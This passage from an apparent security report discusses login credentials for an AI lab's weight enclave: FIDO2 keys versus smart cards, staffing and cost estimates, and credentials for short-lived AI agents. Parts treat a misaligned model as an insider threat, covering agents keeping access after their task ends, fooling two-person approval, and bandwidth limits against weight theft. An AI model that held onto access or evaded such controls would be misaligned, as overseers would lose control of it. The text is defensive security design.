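Nevo proposes that government teams attack important AI systems every quarter, sometimes starting with an insider's credentials. A lab that already tests whether office logins work in the enclave could add a smaller version, in which testers with enclave accounts try to exceed their permissions.

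### Smart cards or security keys?

Many technology companies already give staff security keys that use FIDO2, an open login standard. Like a SIPRNet token, a security key holds private keys on a chip. It differs in how a service learns which public key belongs to whom:

1. When an employee registers, the security key creates a new key pair for that service alone. The service stores the public key with the employee's account.
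2. At each login, the service sends a fresh piece of data, *r*, and the employee's browser adds the service's web address.
3. The security key signs both with the private key for that address, and the service checks the signature.

A fake login page has a different address, so it can't collect a signature that works on the real one. No certificate authority signs the employee's public key, so the lab doesn't have to renew user certificates or distribute revocation lists. An administrator revokes someone's access by deleting their public key from the account.

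However, companies usually register these keys with their single sign-on provider rather than with each system, so better keys alone don't separate the enclave from the office. The enclave needs its own login service, with its own registrations and administrators.

| | Smart card with a certificate | FIDO2 security key |
|---|---|---|
| Links the key to a person | Certificate authority | Login service |
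| Could admit an impostor if compromised | Certificate authority or login server | Login service |
| Way to shut someone out | Revoke the certificate or disable the account | Delete the public key or disable the account |
| Expiry | Built into the certificate | The lab must schedule it |
| Signing code and documents | Yes | Not designed for it |

A lab that uses certificates could keep its most sensitive equipment, the certificate authority, switched off most of the time, because an authority for a few hundred people may get only two or three requests a week. The lab would have to shut people out by disabling their accounts rather than relying on daily revocation lists. A FIDO2 login service, by contrast, has to run whenever anyone might log in. But certificate systems have more parts to configure, and in the Microsoft theft, one missing check defeated the protection of having separate keys.

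For a lab with no experience running certificates, FIDO2 with a separate login service is probably the better choice for authenticating people. The lab would still need some certificates or signing keys for machines and software, because under the SL5 draft, only signed code may run in an enclave.

FIDO2 also lets one security key hold unrelated key pairs for the office and the enclave, a capability that the Defense Department's planners wanted in 2011. A lab should probably still issue two security keys, because a device that moves between networks can carry malicious software, as a thumb drive did in 2008. Many security keys contain a short-range radio, and the draft bans wireless devices from the rooms where people use the protected network. Staff there would therefore need keys that work only through a USB port, and could not use their phones.

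### An enclave with 300 users

Suppose a lab chooses smart cards and follows the CNSS rules as closely as it can. The example makes these assumptions:

- 300 people use the enclave, each with one token and a three-year login certificate. They get no encryption certificates, so the lab doesn't need to store copies of anyone's keys.
- 45 people leave each year and 45 replace them.
- 10 percent of tokens fail or go missing each year.
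- A token costs $80, more than the Defense Department pays, because the lab buys few.
- An employee costs the lab $300,000 a year.

If nobody left, the lab would renew a third of its 300 three-year certificates, or 100, each year. With 15 percent of staff leaving annually, only about 61 percent of those who enroll remain after three years (0.85³ ≈ 0.61). The lab then issues about 117 certificates a year, 45 to newcomers and 72 as renewals. It also replaces about 30 failed or missing tokens. At half an hour of staff time for each certificate or token, the work takes about 74 hours a year, or less than two working weeks.

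Separation of duties requires at least four people: two certificate authority (CA) staff, a registration officer, and an auditor. The two people who work on the CA must normally both be CA staff, because CNSS doesn't let an auditor count as the second person.

Four people are too few to cover illness or vacations. If one of the two certificate authority (CA) staff is away, the other cannot repair the CA alone. One extra person in each role brings the total to seven: three CA staff, two registration officers and two auditors. They would do this work alongside other jobs, as long as those jobs didn't conflict with it. For example, an auditor should not report to the manager of the CA staff.

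Each of the seven, including the auditors, would also have a second token for these duties. The lab would have 307 tokens in use and might keep a year's supply of 75 spares, 45 for newcomers and 30 for replacements.

| First-year cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Seven people, one day a week each | $420,000 |
| Tokens | 382 at $80 | $31,000 |
| Hardware for CA keys | Two devices at $30,000 | $60,000 |
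| Outside audit | One, before opening | $50,000 |
| Total | | $561,000 |

That comes to about $1,870 per user. In later years, the cost would fall to about $1,480 per user, mainly for staff, replacement tokens and an audit every three years. The estimate is most sensitive to staff time. If each person needed half a day a week, the staff cost would halve, while a lab that had to hire seven full-time specialists would pay $2.1 million a year. The estimate excludes the enclave, the vetting of its users and the software that connects it to the tokens.

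A three-year certificate may be longer than a lab needs. If certificates lasted one year, the lab would issue roughly 300 a year. That would take 150 hours at the same rate, which the two registration officers could manage. If someone forgot to revoke a departed employee's certificate, it would expire within a year.

Having two registration officers also makes it easier to recover from the theft of an officer's key. Suppose an attacker steals one officer's key and nobody notices for a year. If the officers share the work equally, the lab must revoke the certificates of about 58 people, and the other officer can re-enroll them in about 29 hours. With only one officer, about 117 people would lose access, and the lab would have to appoint and train a replacement before re-enrolling them.

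A lab could also introduce the system fairly quickly. At ten people a day, enrolling 300 takes six working weeks. The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to switch on full SL5 protection within three to six months of deciding to do so, and enrollment fits within that time. Vetting the users and testing the tokens on every kind of computer would take longer, so a lab that waited for an emergency might have the equipment before it had finished vetting the people who would use it.

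### Credentials for software and AI agents

Programs also need to log in. A backup program may need to read checkpoints, and an AI agent that runs experiments may need to start jobs on a cluster. If these programs use an employee's login, no one can tell from the records whether the person or the program acted.

Under the CNSS rules, the human sponsor of a device certificate must sign for it and control access to its private key. If the sponsor changes jobs, a new sponsor must sign. This works for a router that stays in place for years.

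Having a human sponsor approve each credential does not work for thousands of short-lived agents. A lab that runs 5,000 agents at a time, each lasting an hour, would need 120,000 credentials a day. With 300 sponsors, each would have to approve 400 a day, or one every 72 seconds of an eight-hour day. Sponsors could not review requests at that rate and would start approving them automatically.

A lab could instead assign a sponsor to the service that launches the agents. The sponsor would approve which types of agent the service may start and the maximum permissions for each type. The service would then issue each agent a credential that records its task, the employee who ordered it, its permissions and when the credential expires. CNSS role certificates similarly make one person answerable for a shared key.

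The comparison is imperfect because a router follows its configuration, while an agent chooses many of its own steps, so a sponsor can't reasonably promise that every agent will behave well. The lab would have to rely more on narrow permissions than on the sponsor's judgment, and an agent should never have more access than the employee who assigned its work.

Short certificate lifetimes would also keep the lab's revocation list small. If the lab gave each agent a three-year certificate and revoked it when the agent finished, the list could grow to about 131 million entries. A certificate that expires after an hour hardly needs revoking. CNSS already uses shorter lifetimes in place of revocation checks for some of the servers that report whether certificates are valid. Those servers' own certificates last only 45 days instead of three years.

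The CNSS renewal rule lets devices request their own new certificates and requires their sponsors to authenticate only once every six years. A lab should not copy this rule for agents, because an agent could then keep its access long after its task had ended. The service that launches the agent should renew its credential only if the task is still running and the employee who ordered the task still has access.

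Agents also complicate the two-person rule. If an employee could count their own agent as the second person, one dishonest employee could approve any request alone. Two agents built on the same model aren't independent either, since the same trick may fool both. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires at least one fully vetted custodian for operations on weights. A lab would be safer if it required two people to approve each request and limited agents to preparing it.

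Most agents don't need to enter the enclave. Under the draft, the model runs inside it, but the experiments the model designs run in confined environments elsewhere on the protected network. An agent can send questions to the model and receive answers without being able to read the weights, so its credential grants much less access.

This arrangement increases the traffic leaving the enclave. If 5,000 agents each receive 50 tokens a second (a token is a word fragment of about four bytes), the enclave must send out about 1 megabyte a second. A thief who could use the whole connection would then need 23 days to copy 2 terabytes of weights, compared with six months under the lower limit. The draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning before answers leave, which would allow a limit below 1 megabyte a second.

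The draft treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider but leaves specific defenses to later revisions. The *SL5 Control Catalog* includes an optional set of controls called "AI as Insider Threat", where rules on agents' credentials would fit well.

### Would separation slow research too much?

The main practical objection is that researchers need to work quickly, and a second login, a second computer and restrictions on moving files all slow them down. Nevo points out that a lab that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't.

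Delays can also weaken security. A researcher who finds the enclave slow might keep a checkpoint somewhere more convenient or share a login, as the NSA says Snowden's coworker did. If people routinely avoid the separate system, it could be less secure than a single system they use properly.

Supporters can reply that a small enclave limits how many people need the extra login. Suppose the lab has 5,000 employees and the login takes each user five minutes a day. For 300 users, that is 25 hours a day, or the time of about three full-time employees, worth $900,000 a year. For the whole company, it would be about 52 employees and $15.6 million. Even for the small group, the lost time costs about twice as much as running the credential system, so a lab should be willing to spend more on tokens and support that make logins faster.

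This reply works well for separate logins but less well for the rest of the SL5 draft. The draft bans interactive coding in the enclave, so a researcher who changes a line can't run the program again until someone has tested and signed the new version. That could take hours rather than minutes. A lab could avoid this delay by adopting separate credentials without the draft's rules on code, but it would give up some protection against malicious software.

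The draft's physical rules also apply outside the enclave. Everyone who uses the wider protected network must work from a secured room, which only people at the highest of the five sensitivity levels may enter without an escort. A researcher who never works with the weights would therefore need either the most intensive vetting or an escort. If 1,500 people used that network and only 300 had access to the enclave, the other 1,200 would avoid the enclave's login and coding rules but would still need the vetting or an escort. A lab could reduce this burden by creating less restricted rooms for work that can't reach the weights, but this would depart from the draft.

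The SL5 Task Force tries to avoid the conflict by preparing the strictest measures now and letting labs decide later whether to activate them. That makes sense for buildings and chips, which take years. Separate logins are cheap enough to use from the start, and a lab that adopted them early would learn where people get stuck. The lab could begin with 30 volunteers for a month, record how long they spend on logins and replacement tokens, and search its office systems for copies of model weights that should not be there.
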